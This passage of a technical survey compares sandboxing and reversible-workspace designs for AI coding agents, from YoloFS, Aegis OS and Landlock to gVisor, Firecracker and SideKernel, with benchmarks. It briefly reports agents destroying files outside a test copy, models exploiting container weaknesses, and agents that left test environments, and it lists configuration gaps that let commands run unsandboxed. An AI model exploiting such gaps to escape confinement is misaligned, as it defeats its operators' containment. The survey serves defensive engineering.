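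YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built in response, sits between the agent's commands and the whole disk. It lets the agent change files freely but asks the user about access to sensitive places. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a project containing a malicious dependency (outside code that the project uses):

1. The agent runs the build command without asking for approval.
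2. The dependency tries to read the user's SSH key, which can log in to other computers. YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user which file it wants. The user refuses.
3. The dependency changes other files. YoloFS stages these changes, so the agent's programs see them but the real files stay the same.
4. When the command ends, YoloFS saves a snapshot of the staged files and shows the agent what changed and what the user refused. The agent returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different dependency.
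5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can do neither.

YoloFS lets users set a rule for any file or folder: allow everything, ask before any access, ask only before writing, allow only reading, or deny everything. A folder's rule also covers its contents, except those with their own rules. Because the rules apply to files, they work no matter which program tries to open a file. Users can change a rule while the agent is running. If YoloFS asks for permission and nobody answers in time, it refuses the request.

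YoloFS avoids the slowdown of stacked layers by keeping one current map from each path to where its contents are stored. Renaming a file changes only the map. A separate journal records the history, and YoloFS uses it to rebuild an earlier map when the agent returns to an earlier snapshot. Normal reads never search old snapshots, so the number of snapshots doesn't affect read speed. In a test that repeatedly edited and compiled the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as the normal file system except for 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS.

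YoloFS runs in the kernel, so users need administrator rights to install it, and a flaw in its code could endanger the whole machine. It also runs only on Linux.

### How well agents corrected their own mistakes

Zhong and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Code 11 routine jobs in which the command secretly damaged files. For example, one code formatter deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten of the jobs and prompted the user before running the command in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and undid the damage in eight, without being told to look for harmful changes.

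In the other three jobs, the agent mistook the damage for part of the work. In one, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder and treated this as normal. The real files were safe because the changes were only staged, but a user would have had to notice the problem before committing them. The experiment didn't test whether users would. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the damage was easier to spot than it would be among thousands of changed files.

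Another test used 112 simple file tasks. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task. The test software approved requests automatically, so the result shows that YoloFS interrupts people less often than Claude Code's usual prompts, but not that people make better decisions when interrupted.

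### When someone else changes the same file

Suppose a developer corrects line 10 of `settings.json` while an agent changes line 40 in its private copy. If the harness commits by replacing the original with the agent's copy, the developer's correction is lost. Likewise, if two agents edit separate copies of the file, the second commit erases the first agent's changes.

OverlayFS does not protect against changes to the original files while the overlay is in use, and Brown warns that its behaviour is then undefined. BranchFS prevents the conflict by making the original workspace read-only while agents work on branches of it. Once one agent commits, BranchFS invalidates the other branches. This suits several agents trying different fixes for the same bug, since the user needs only one. It wastes work if the agents are building different features, and the developer cannot edit the workspace while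 the agents work. YoloFS installs the agent's version of each file at commit and leaves conflicts between sessions to other tools, so developers who kept working should check carefully during review that their own edits are not lost.

Aegis OS merges the changes instead. It compares the agent's version and the current original with the file as it was when the agent started. In the example, it would keep both edits because they affect different lines. If both edits had changed line 10, Aegis OS would reject the agent's whole commit and report the line. Zhao had three agents add features to different parts of one file. All three features survived in Aegis OS, but only the last agent's survived when the agents wrote directly to a shared file.

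Edits to different lines can still be incompatible. If one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name, the edits merge without conflict but the program won't compile. Aegis OS can check the merged project, for example by compiling it, before changing any original files. In Zhao's tests, it caught this mistake in all 10 trials. It also caught conflicting edits to the same line in all 10 trials of a separate set. Each set repeated one simple scenario, however, and a compiler can't catch every incompatibility.

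Many developers use Git worktrees for the same purpose. Git is a program that records a project's history, and a worktree is an extra working folder with its own branch, or line of changes. Agents in separate worktrees can't accidentally overwrite each other's working files, and Git merges their branches later. Worktrees share the project's history, but Git writes a new copy of every file it tracks into each one. Each worktree of Zhao's test project took about 78 megabytes, although *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes worktrees as taking almost no disk space.

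Worktrees are easy to use because most software projects already have Git, but they cover less than the other methods. Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the developer has told it to ignore, which often include settings with passwords. It also doesn't stop a command from changing files outside its worktree. Claude Code adds checks that block many changes to the main project folder, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), but all worktrees still share the `.git` folder that holds the history. The assistant in *KISS Sorcar* (2026) works directly on the user's files if the folder has no Git history, so users could wrongly assume they can discard its changes.

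Studies disagree about how much worktrees help agents work together. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared them with a shared folder in which a managing agent told the others to avoid each other's files. Worktrees raised the score from 56.1% to 59.1% on a set of programming tasks and from 55.5% to 63.3% on tasks that reproduce research papers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, found little difference between worktrees and a shared folder with such instructions. Their own system, which lets agents see each other's work and reports a conflict as soon as an agent writes, scored 46.2, while agents that were only told to keep apart scored 24.0. Complete separation may hurt when the parts of a program depend on each other, because agents can build on incompatible assumptions for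 hours before the merge reveals the problem.

In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of the 14 developers interviewed divided work among several agents so that the agents wouldn't change each other's results. One said that reconciling overlapping changes had taken longer than doing the tasks one after another.

### Reversible changes and confinement

Copy-on-write protects files from accidental damage, as long as the workspace covers those files and someone notices the damage before committing the changes. In the September incident, the agent followed folder links out of a test copy and deleted the originals. BranchFS might not have prevented this, because links with absolute paths can lead out of its workspace to the real files. YoloFS covers the whole disk, so it would have staged the deletions.

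Copy-on-write doesn't prevent leaks, because discarding a workspace can't take back a password that the agent has already sent to an outsider. YoloFS protects the SSH key in its example by asking permission, not by staging changes. By default, it lets the agent read everything in the project folder, and it doesn't control the network, so a password in that folder could still leak.

Zhao's tests show the difference between reversibility and confinement, which limits what the agent can reach. With the operating-system sandbox switched off, Aegis OS still gave agents a copy-on-write workspace, but all 10 attempts to read stored credentials and all 10 attempts to write outside the workspace succeeded. A sandbox without copy-on-write let agents write to the live project, so it stopped none of 10 destructive changes there. Zhao designed these attacks to test particular parts of Aegis OS, so the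 results show what each part does but not how well the system would withstand an unfamiliar attack.

The workspace stops protecting the real files from changes once those changes are committed. Aegis OS normally asks the user to approve each commit, but users can grant a lease that lets commits through for an hour. Zhao estimated from 28,087 recorded tool calls at one organisation that asking before every change would have interrupted 53% of the calls, asking at each commit about 5%, and using leases about 1%. But during a lease, a mistaken edit can reach the real project before anyone has seen it. Aegis OS still asks about build scripts and other files that tools run automatically, but not about ordinary source code, which can do just as much harm when the developer next runs the program.

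Actions outside the file system are harder to reverse. Discarding a workspace restores a database stored as a file inside it, but not one on a separate server, and it can't recall an email or cancel a payment. A refund can compensate for a payment, but *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that some actions, such as sending an email, have no compensating action. Compensation also becomes harder when several agents' actions depend on each other.

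Restoring an earlier state can cause new harm. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that asks a service for an access key and fails before recording the result. After the harness restores the earlier state, the agent has no record of the request and repeats it, so the service issues a second key. If the request were a payment, the customer could pay twice.

One solution is to hold back actions that affect outside systems until the user commits the files. Wang and Zheng propose this for BranchFS but haven't built it. Huang and colleagues suggest restricting the network or requiring approval for such actions. Other fixes need help from the outside services. If each request has a unique identifier, a service can refuse to run the same request twice. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that services also treat an agent's changes as tentative until the agent confirms them, so that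 a mistaken order for ten servers would lapse if never confirmed.

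## Restricting real processes with operating-system rules and containers

A copy-on-write workspace protects a project's files, but programs running in it may still be able to read the user's keys and contact any server. The operating system can prevent this because every program must go through the kernel to open a file or a connection. A harness can give the kernel stricter rules for the agent's commands, which then run as ordinary processes with fewer rights. Computation runs at normal speed because the processor still runs the programs directly.

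### What Linux and macOS can restrict

When an agent runs a project's tests, they might load a malicious package that tries to send the user's SSH key to an outside server. Linux has several features that can stop this, and most sandboxes combine them.

Landlock limits which files and network ports a process can use. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains that any process can restrict itself this way without administrator rights. The process lists the kinds of action Landlock should control, such as reading files or connecting over TCP, and the kernel refuses every action of those kinds unless a rule allows it. For example, if the rules allow reading only in `/usr` and the project folder, the process can't open an SSH key stored elsewhere. Any programs the process starts inherit its restrictions and can add more, but they can't remove any.

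Landlock's network rules restrict connections by port, not by host. Secure websites normally use port 443, so a rule that lets the tests download data from one site also lets them contact any other site that uses that port. The available rules also depend on the kernel version. Landlock gained rules for TCP in its fourth version and for UDP, another network protocol, in its tenth. Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever rules the kernel supports. This gives users some protection on older kernels, but the sandbox may leave UDP traffic unrestricted there.

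seccomp limits which system calls a process can make. The sandbox gives the kernel a small filter program that checks the number and arguments of each call. The filter can block one type of call completely, but it can't allow one file and refuse another. A program passes a file's name as a pointer to text in its memory, and the filter can't follow pointers. This avoids a race in which the program changes the text after the filter has checked it. According to Linux kernel documentation, system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for reducing how much of the kernel a program can reach.

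Namespaces control what a process can see. They can give it a different set of folders, processes and network connections from the rest of the computer. If the sandbox leaves out the folder with the SSH key, the malicious package finds nothing at that path. A network namespace with no outside connection would also stop the package from sending the key directly. The bubblewrap tool sets up namespaces for a command without needing administrator rights.

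Bubblewrap relies on user namespaces, which give an ordinary process administrator powers that apply only inside the namespace. Salaün warns that these powers can expose more of the kernel to attack unless the sandbox restricts them too. By default, Ubuntu 24.04 stops bubblewrap from creating user namespaces, so users have to install an exception before they can use bubblewrap.

On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt framework can restrict access to both files and the network. The harness starts a command with a profile of rules, and macOS enforces them on the command and every process it starts.

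### What Claude Code and Codex use by default

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use these features, but only Codex turns its sandbox on by default. The table compares their local sandboxes, as described in Anthropic's documentation and in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Permissions*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
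| Linux | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback |
| Windows without its Linux subsystem | No sandbox | OpenAI's own Windows sandbox |
| Where commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | The workspace, including temporary folders |
| Network | Through a proxy, usually with approval for each new host | Off |

OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox because Windows has no ready equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap.

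Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole disk by default, including files that hold passwords and keys. Codex's default appears to be similar, since OpenAI describes a separate profile for users who want to block reads outside the workspace. Keeping these files secret therefore depends mainly on the network limits. In the example, the malicious package could read the SSH key but could send it only to an allowed host. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as github.com can let data leak.

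Anthropic added the sandbox partly because people had stopped paying attention to permission prompts. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of them. The sandbox reduced prompts by 84% because Claude Code could run commands inside it without asking.

A sandbox can therefore save time overall. If a user would otherwise approve ten commands in the earlier 40-step task, taking five seconds over each, an 84% reduction in approvals would save about 42 seconds. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an older version of the documentation, describes the sandbox's overhead as minimal but gives no measurements. Wang and Zheng list a start time of about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and similar tools, which would add 1.2 seconds over 40 commands.

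Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and local tool servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic therefore considers the sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap restrictions to everything in the session.

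### How Sandlock divides the work

Sandlock gives the kernel the rules that are easy to settle before a program starts, such as which folders it may write to. It sends a supervisor, an ordinary program outside the sandbox, only the decisions that depend on what the program does, such as which address it tries to contact.

Suppose an agent runs a Python script that may read the project folder and contact `api.example.com`:

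1. Sandlock looks up the host's network address and fixes it for the whole run. It also creates a new process but doesn't let it run the script yet.
2. The new process applies Landlock rules to itself. These cover files, ports and communication with other processes.
3. It then installs a seccomp filter, which sorts system calls into those the kernel refuses, those it sends to the supervisor and those it handles as usual.
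4. Once the supervisor is ready, the script starts. When it reads a project file, the kernel checks the Landlock rules without involving the supervisor.
5. When the script tries to open a connection, the kernel pauses it and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address from the script's memory and checks the copy against the allowed address.
6. If the address matches, the supervisor makes the connection for the script, using its own copy. Nothing in the script can change the destination after the check.

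If Sandlock can't make a decision without such a race, it refuses the operation.

The supervisor allows more precise network rules than Landlock, which filters by port number. It can send web traffic through a local proxy that lets a program fetch data from a service but not post any. For encrypted traffic, the program must trust a certificate from the sandbox so that the proxy can read the requests.

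Developers can also tighten the rules during a run. For example, installing packages needs the network but running the tests may not, so a developer can write a function that cuts off the network when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng caution that recognising a program by its name is not a security boundary, because hostile code can rename programs. A malicious package might therefore avoid triggering the change and keep its network access.

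For tasks that mix private data with network access, Sandlock can run a chain of commands with different rights. One command could total a private spreadsheet without network access, then pass the result to another that can use the network but can't open the spreadsheet. But Sandlock doesn't check what passes between them, so if an attacker hijacked the first command, it could include private rows in its output.

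### What the Sandlock tests measured

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a six-core Linux workstation with 8 gigabytes of memory. They first ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or contact a host that wasn't on the list. Sandlock behaved as configured in all ten. The checks show that its rules work, but they don't test it against someone trying to break out.

To measure start-up time, Wang and Zheng ran `/bin/echo`, which prints text and exits, and took the median of 20 runs. With Sandlock, the command took about 6 milliseconds, of which Sandlock added about 5. Docker took 44 times as long, or about 260 milliseconds. Starting a new sandbox at each of 40 steps would therefore add about 0.2 seconds with Sandlock and 10 seconds with Docker. A harness could avoid the repeated Docker start-ups by keeping one container open.

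They tested running speed with Redis, a database that handles many small requests. Each run sent 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients, and the results are medians of five runs:

| | No sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |

These differences are within the normal variation between runs. Docker reached only about 76% of the speed without a sandbox.

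Sandlock is slower when its rules name particular hosts, because the supervisor then has to handle every outgoing message. In a test with 256-byte messages, a request and reply took 55 microseconds with Sandlock, 20 without a sandbox and 19 with Docker. At that rate, 10,000 exchanges in a row would take only about 0.35 seconds longer with Sandlock than without a sandbox, so Wang and Zheng reasonably judge the delay unimportant next to model calls that take 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds.

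A more important gap is the lack of timings for file-heavy work. Wang and Zheng ran `make`, `node` and `pytest` successfully but don't report how long they took. In Sandlock's default copy-on-write mode, the supervisor also intercepts file operations. A large build may open thousands of files, so the Redis result is a poor guide to how fast an agent could compile a project in that mode.

Wang and Zheng trust the kernel, the supervisor and the harness. Their threat model excludes kernel flaws, deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources, attackers who already have administrator rights on the machine, and side channels (indirect leaks such as Spectre).

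### What a container adds

Containers also use namespaces and seccomp, but add resource limits and a separate set of files. The kernel can cap a container's memory, processor time and number of processes through control groups, or cgroups. It enforces the memory limit as it allocates memory, so the limit is harder to get around than Sandlock's running count.

A container's files come from its image, which can hold a complete set of Linux tools and libraries. An agent can install packages or change system settings inside the container without altering the host. This suits work that needs particular software versions, whereas a command run under Landlock or Seatbelt normally uses the software installed on the host.

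Before a program can start, Docker must assemble the image's layers into a file system, create the namespaces and set up the container's network. Wang and Zheng attribute Docker's slow start to the image and namespace setup. They list a start time of about 300 milliseconds for Docker running without administrator rights, ten times their figure for bubblewrap. Bubblewrap also creates namespaces, so most of Docker's delay probably comes from preparing the image and from Docker's own management work.

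Once a container is running, its programs run at close to native speed because the processor runs their instructions directly and, unlike in gVisor, their system calls go straight to the host's kernel. Docker's 24% loss in the Redis test is an exception that Wang and Zheng don't explain. Docker matched the unsandboxed speed in the test of single exchanges, so the loss may come from how its network handles many clients at once. Such a delay wouldn't affect a long calculation.

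In its deployment guide, Anthropic rates the overhead of containers as low but their isolation as "setup dependent". Docker's default seccomp filter blocks about 44 system calls, and developers can block more. Anthropic gives an example of a stricter container that runs as an ordinary user with no external network and read-only access to the code. It is limited to 2 gigabytes of memory and 100 processes.

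Running an agent's local sandbox inside a container provides two layers of isolation, but the container may block the namespaces that bubblewrap needs. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for this case. OpenAI suggests turning off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container, but only for trusted projects. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

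### How configuration mistakes weaken the boundary

A sandbox may not be running when a user thinks it is. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, although users can set it to refuse to start instead. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex tries a bundled replacement and warns the user at start-up. Codex also refuses to run some commands when it can't enforce the chosen rules.

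When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve the retry, but if a rule already allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. A user who wrote the rule to avoid repeated prompts may not realise that it also lets the command run outside the sandbox. Anthropic provides a setting that turns these retries off.

Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users who need it have to exempt it. Exempt commands run with the user's full access. If such a command takes instructions from a project file, the agent can edit that file to influence what happens outside the sandbox. Giving sandboxed code direct access to Docker's control connection is just as risky, because it effectively gives that code access to the host.

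Both agents protect some files inside the folders where commands can write. Claude Code blocks changes to its own settings and to scripts that Git runs automatically, since these could later run outside the sandbox. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, which is safer but prevents the agent from committing its work from inside the sandbox.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the software around a boundary often fails before the boundary does. The company reports that seccomp, gVisor and its virtual machines have been dependable, but that its own network proxy failed. In one case, files could leave a virtual machine through Anthropic's own service, which had to be on the list of allowed hosts. The company also received reports of three flaws that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. This is only one company's record, but it suggests that developers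 should test their own rules and proxies before adopting a stronger boundary.

### Flaws in the shared kernel

A correctly configured sandbox can still fail if the agent's code makes an allowed system call that reaches a flaw in the host's kernel. Adding more kernel rules gives limited protection because the same kernel enforces all of them. Code that took control of the kernel could bypass Landlock, seccomp, namespaces and cgroups.

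seccomp can reduce this risk by blocking calls that lead to flawed code. But an agent that compiles software and installs packages needs many kinds of system call, so a filter strict enough to exclude most of the kernel would also stop it from working.

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that models could identify and exploit weaknesses planted in container sandboxes. Because models can do this, a sandbox's strength depends partly on how quickly the operator updates the kernel. A known flaw remains usable until the operator installs the fix, which often means restarting the machine. Two identical containers can therefore offer very different protection if one host receives fixes within a day and the other waits a month.

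Installing updates promptly doesn't protect against unreported flaws. On a single-user laptop, that risk may be acceptable in return for a start-up delay of a few milliseconds. For services that run code from hostile customers, Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, which gives each sandbox its own kernel.

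## User-space kernels and microVMs

A sandbox can make flaws in the host's kernel harder to reach by giving the agent's code a different kernel. A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that answers most system calls in place of the host's kernel. A microVM is a virtual machine with its own kernel and very few emulated devices, built to start quickly. Firecracker runs microVMs, and Prasakis notes that Amazon uses it to run customers' code in its cloud. Kata Containers gives each container a small virtual machine. Unlike isolates and simulated shells, all three systems can run compilers, package managers and test suites.

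### One file read through gVisor

Suppose an agent runs `cat README.md` inside gVisor. The sandbox's kernel is a program called the Sentry. A separate process, the Gofer, manages the container's files. They handle the read as follows:

1. `cat` runs directly on the processor until it makes the system call to open the file. gVisor intercepts the call and gives it to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry runs its own version of the call. If the file were in temporary storage inside the sandbox, the Sentry could finish the job alone.
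3. README.md is on the host, so the Sentry asks the Gofer for it. The Gofer opens the file and returns a descriptor for it.
4. When `cat` asks for the contents, the Sentry reads them through the descriptor with a system call of its own and passes them to `cat`.

The Sentry never forwards a system call from the sandbox, so the agent's code can't control the exact arguments that reach the host. For file access, gVisor offers a stricter setting in which the Gofer does all the reading and writing, and a looser one, called directfs, in which the Sentry can open files itself.

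To escape, an attacker would have to take control of the Sentry and then break out of it. The Sentry reimplements about 200 Linux system calls, any of which could have a flaw, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026). gVisor's developers wrote it in Go because the language prevents many memory errors. An attacker who controlled the Sentry could use only about 70 of the host's system calls and would still be restricted by seccomp and namespaces. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* therefore doesn't count control of the Sentry as an escape. The Gofer is another possible target, since it has slightly more access to the host than the Sentry does.

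gVisor's rewritten kernel leaves out specialised features because each one would add code that an attacker could exploit. Most software still runs, but programs that depend on those features may fail.

### The same read through Firecracker

In a microVM, `cat` uses a real Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe how a guest kernel exchanges data with virtual devices. With Firecracker, the read works like this:

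1. `cat` asks the guest kernel for README.md. If the guest kernel still has the file in its cache from an earlier read, it answers immediately and nothing leaves the virtual machine.
2. Otherwise, the guest kernel's disk driver writes a request into memory that it shares with the virtual disk. It adds the request to a queue and signals the device.
3. The signal goes to the hypervisor. Firecracker uses KVM, a hypervisor built into the host's Linux kernel, which alerts the Firecracker process.
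4. Firecracker reads the data from the host file that holds the virtual disk, puts it in the shared memory and signals the guest kernel, which gives it to `cat`.

An attacker who took over the guest kernel would control everything in the virtual machine, but the processor would still block access to the host's memory. The attacker would need a second flaw in Firecracker's virtual devices, KVM or the processor to reach the host. shayon.dev describes such flaws as rare and highly prized.

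shayon.dev ranks microVMs above gVisor for strength, but gVisor's developers warn against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer. Some virtual devices run partly in the host's kernel and can be more complicated than a simple system call. The program that provides the other devices often has no sandbox of its own, so a flaw in it could expose the whole host.

The tests by Andronchik and Lokhmakov also don't show which design isolates code more strongly, because the microVM product arrakis did better than gVisor on one measure and worse on the other. Code in arrakis could reach more of the risky kernel features, probably because a microVM contains a full Linux kernel, but an attacker who breaks that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. The evidence that either design is stronger than an ordinary container is much better than the evidence for ranking one above the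 other.

Neither user-space kernels nor microVMs are unbreakable. Abdollahi and colleagues cite agents that escaped from containers and virtual machines through configuration mistakes and software flaws. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had left their test environments.

### Overhead by kind of work

*Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) compares several container systems using the same tests on one eight-core machine. Moore and Zenla develop Edera, a competing product that runs each container in a virtual machine on a different hypervisor, Xen. The table gives averages of five runs. The start-up column covers everything until the container starts, with its image already on disk.

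| System | Start-up | Prime-number test (higher is faster) | Time to build the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | 572 ms | 368 | 1 |
| gVisor | 684 ms | 367 | 1.7 to 2.6 times Docker's |
| Edera | 1,121 ms | 360 | 1.05 times Docker's |
| Kata Containers | 1,913 ms | 367 | 1.6 to 2.2 times Docker's |
| Firecracker | 2,422 ms | 184 | Did not run |

The build times for gVisor and Kata are ranges because Moore and Zenla report only that Edera was 59% "faster" than gVisor and 52% "faster" than Kata, and these percentages could measure either the reduction in time or the increase in speed.

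Both designs add almost no overhead to calculation, because the processor runs the program's instructions directly. gVisor and Kata came within 1% of Docker. Firecracker's score was half as high, but Moore and Zenla suspect that the container software they used with it made poor use of the four processor cores. Kata's result supports this explanation, since Kata also ran in a virtual machine on KVM.

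gVisor is slower at work that makes many system calls. It came last in the tests of creating processes and starting programs. Firecracker and Kata actually created processes faster than Docker. Their guest kernels handle such calls without involving the host, which explains why they weren't slower but not why they were faster.

A software build combines these delays because it starts many short programs and opens thousands of files. A 10-minute build in Docker would take 17 to 26 minutes in gVisor. Choi and colleagues found that shell commands took 39% of the time on coding tasks, so if every command slowed down this much, gVisor would lengthen those tasks by 27% to 62%. Most commands are probably less demanding than a kernel build, but an agent that compiles large projects would lose minutes. Kata was also slow in builds despite its quick system calls. Moore and Zenla don't explain why,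 but file access is a likely cause.

gVisor usually slows file access the most, according to its *Production guide*. A guest kernel keeps recently read data in its own cache, which speeds up repeated reads but can store the same data twice. gVisor leaves more of the caching to the host, which saves memory but means the sandbox has to contact the host more often. Operators can configure gVisor to cache more if their workload allows it.

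Maiti's figure of 20% to 40% for sequential reads is much lower than the slowdown in the build test. The two results don't conflict, because reading one large file from start to finish needs few system calls for the amount of data it delivers. But Maiti doesn't explain how the figure was measured and describes the gVisor set-up as the target of a migration still under way, so the figure is better treated as an estimate than as a result from months of use.

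Network overhead depends on how many small exchanges a program makes. An agent that downloads a few packages would not notice Maiti's 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection. When Moore and Zenla sent 10,000 requests to a small web server, they recorded 15 milliseconds for Docker, 18 for Edera and 220 for gVisor. A server could hardly answer 10,000 requests in 15 milliseconds, so these are probably times for one request or a small group. Still, gVisor took almost 15 times as long as Docker, which suggests that it is a poor place to test a web server's performance under heavy load.

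Older benchmarks exaggerate how much gVisor slows programs. gVisor's *Performance Guide* shows large slowdowns for databases and web servers, but most of its tests used a slower method of intercepting system calls. Moore and Zenla tested gVisor with Systrap, the newer default. In August 2026, a user who had found gVisor five to six times faster than an ordinary container at reading and writing small blocks asked about the guide on gVisor's mailing list (Junior, 2026, *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*). Zach Koopmans replied that something must be wrong with the user's test, and that the guide was about six years old and needed a refresh.

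### Why Firecracker's start-up times differ

Published start-up times for Firecracker range from about 0.1 to 2.4 seconds, mainly because people time different things:

- The often-cited 125 milliseconds comes from Firecracker's developers. Moore and Zenla note that the developers timed only the boot of the virtual machine.
- Wang and Zheng list about 100 milliseconds in their comparison table. They didn't test Firecracker themselves and don't say what the figure includes, but it is close enough to the developers' number that it probably also means boot time.
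- Moore and Zenla's 2.4 seconds runs from the start of the virtual machine until a container inside it has started.

Running a standard container image in Firecracker should therefore take closer to the longest figure. An operator who puts the agent's tools directly on the virtual disk can skip the container, which should bring the time closer to the shortest.

The difference matters only if the harness starts microVMs often. In the earlier 40-step task, starting a new microVM at every step would add 5 seconds at 125 milliseconds each, or 97 seconds at 2.4 seconds each. Using one microVM for the whole task would add at most 2.4 seconds, compared with the two minutes spent waiting for the model. Operators can shorten that delay by restoring a saved copy of a running machine.

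gVisor starts faster because it has no second operating system to boot. It added about 0.11 seconds to Docker's start-up time in Moore and Zenla's test. Wang and Zheng list 200 milliseconds for gVisor, again without testing it. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start-up delay in its own tests to Docker and suggests running gVisor without it.

### Where microVMs can run

A rented cloud server is usually a virtual machine already, so running microVMs on it requires nested virtualisation, which means running one virtual machine inside another. If the cloud provider doesn't allow this, the operator has to rent a whole physical machine. Moore and Zenla report that Amazon's physical machines start at more than $4 an hour, while its smallest virtual ones cost less than a cent. The physical machines are far larger, but an operator who needs only a few sandboxes would still have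 to pay for a whole one.

gVisor runs inside ordinary virtual machines, and gVisor's website presents this as a reason to prefer it for large numbers of sandboxes. It does lose some speed there, because its fastest mode works best on physical machines.

These practical limits can determine which sandbox even a large company uses. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for training coding agents. The service used ordinary containers because microVMs would have needed physical machines or nested virtualisation, and gVisor only partly supports the network filter that the service uses to block outgoing traffic. The paper doesn't measure how much gVisor would have slowed the work, so the choice of containers isn't evidence that gVisor is too slow. It also doesn't claim that the containers could stop a malicious program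 elsewhere on the same machine.

### SideKernel on a Mac

Prasakis built SideKernel to make a microVM convenient enough for everyday coding. The survey behind it included 33 people who were using or had used a sandbox for their coding agents. Eight had trouble with network connections, eight disliked setting up their tools again and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow or slowed down their computer. Among the 35 people who had never used one, 21 had never considered it. The sample is small and informal, but it suggests that faster isolation alone wouldn't persuade many more developers to use a sandbox.

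A developer starts SideKernel by typing `sidekernel` in a project folder, which creates a new microVM using macOS's built-in virtualisation software. The microVM runs a small Linux kernel from the Kata project, with Ubuntu's programs and files on top. A helper program inside the microVM connects the project folder, so the agent edits the real files. The developer can then start Claude Code, the only agent SideKernel supports so far, with the same login and add-ons as on the Mac.

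Several features address the complaints from the survey:

- The agent can request a file from outside the project, and the user approves or refuses the request on the Mac.
- If the agent starts a web server, SideKernel automatically makes it available in the Mac's browser.
- A `save` command keeps installed packages and settings for later sandboxes.
- A program on the Mac adds Claude's access key to outgoing requests, so the key stays out of the microVM after the first login.

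Prasakis accepts some risks in return. The agent can read, change or delete anything in the project folder. A malicious agent could also use the automatic connections to offer a harmful service on the user's machine. A switch blocks all internet traffic except to Claude's model service, but it can't make exceptions for other sites, so a user whose agent needs to install a package has to open the whole network.

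Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes for Macs, using 23 tests of whether a feature existed:

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup (9 tests) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM (each) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A sandbox passed a test if it had a built-in way to do the job, however awkward. Prasakis based the tests on the complaints that SideKernel was designed to fix, which gave SideKernel an advantage. None of the five sandboxes could notify a program running inside it when the user edited a file on the Mac. Tools that rebuild a project after each edit often depend on such notifications.

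The tests didn't measure speed, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. Its claim to strong isolation rests on the general design of microVMs, not on evidence about SideKernel itself. It also can't run Mac software because the system inside the microVM is Linux, so it doesn't suit an agent that builds Mac apps.

### What a separate kernel leaves open

Docker Sandboxes, which tied with SideKernel, also run each agent in a microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that each microVM contains its own copy of Docker. An agent can therefore build and run containers without access to the Docker software on the host, which Claude Code's local sandbox can't offer. The agent has administrator rights inside the microVM because Docker relies on the microVM to contain it. The remaining risks come mostly from connections that users or developers deliberately make through the boundary.

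One is the project folder, where the agent's edits appear on the host immediately by default. As with a writable mount in Monty, a build script the agent has altered may later run on the host with the user's full permissions. Docker warns that changes to scripts Git runs automatically are easy to miss because Git's usual list of changes doesn't include them. It tells users to treat files the agent has changed like a contribution from someone they don't trust.

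A shared project folder can also expose files outside it. A hard link is a second name for a file, so if the folder contains a hard link to a file elsewhere on the disk, the agent can read and change that file.

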